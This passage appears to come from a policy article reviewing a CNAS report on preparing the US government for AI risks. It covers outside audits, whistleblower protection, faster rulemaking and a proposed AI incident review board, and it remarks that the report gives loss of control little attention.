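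An outside auditor could be an improvement, but the accord sets no date by which auditors must finish. A company could hire one by New Year's Eve, receive the findings two years later and still have met the deadline. An audit's value will also depend on what the auditor can see and publish, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic showed. The White House is considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

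### "Prepared, Not Paralyzed"

Egan and colleagues shifted CNAS's advice from understanding the risks to preparing the government for them. They argue that the government needs to notice new dangers (situational awareness), change policy quickly (policy agility) and contain incidents (incident response). They make nine main recommendations.

To improve situational awareness, "Catalyzing Crisis" recommends a stronger CAISI and better legal protection for whistleblowers. Existing protections mostly cover people who report illegal acts, but an employee might discover a dangerous model that no law forbids building. The primer recommends voluntary information sharing for now, and a plan for mandatory reporting and testing in case the voluntary approach fails.

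Egan and colleagues argue for agility because AI advances faster than government acts. A federal rule typically takes two to three years. In the 180 days between Trump's January 2025 order on AI and the Action Plan it commissioned, the length of software tasks that AI could complete nearly tripled. Two years contain about four such periods, so at that pace the tasks would be up to 81 (3^4) times as long by the time even a fairly quick rule took effect. The trend may not hold, but a rule based on what models can do today could easily be obsolete by then. Egan and colleagues therefore want agencies to work out beforehand which legal powers they would use in particular scenarios. They also propose regular reports to Congress, initially every quarter, so that legislators know which powers are missing.

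For incident response, "Catalyzing Crisis" recommends joint exercises with AI companies and a permanent board to investigate AI incidents. The proposal draws on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated a 2023 breach in which Chinese hackers got into American officials' email through Microsoft's systems. Microsoft had misstated the cause in public, and the review board found the company's security culture "inadequate". But the review board's members worked part-time and couldn't compel companies to give evidence. They completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed them in early 2025.

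The proposed replacement would have full-time members, the power to demand evidence, and legal protections for companies that cooperate. It would address deficient safety cultures and engineering memory, which the primer's headline recommendations do not. If the board published its findings, every developer could learn from one company's accident. This would be especially useful for near misses, which companies have little reason to publicize.

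Loss of control gets very little space in the report. In their introduction, Egan and colleagues list it with automated cyberattacks and biosecurity risks as a danger that demands serious attention. When discussing CAISI's research, they describe keeping models controllable as a vital, unsolved problem. None of their nine main recommendations specifically addresses loss of control, although whistleblowers, exercises and an investigation board could all help.

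Their proposed budget for CAISI reflects the same priorities. It funds ten experts on cybersecurity, ten on biology, ten to look for Chinese Communist Party influence in models, and five on risks from foreign adversaries. None of the positions is specifically for alignment or loss of control, though the 20 general evaluation and AI scientists could work on them. Withers returned to the subject four months later in CNAS's working paper on alignment.
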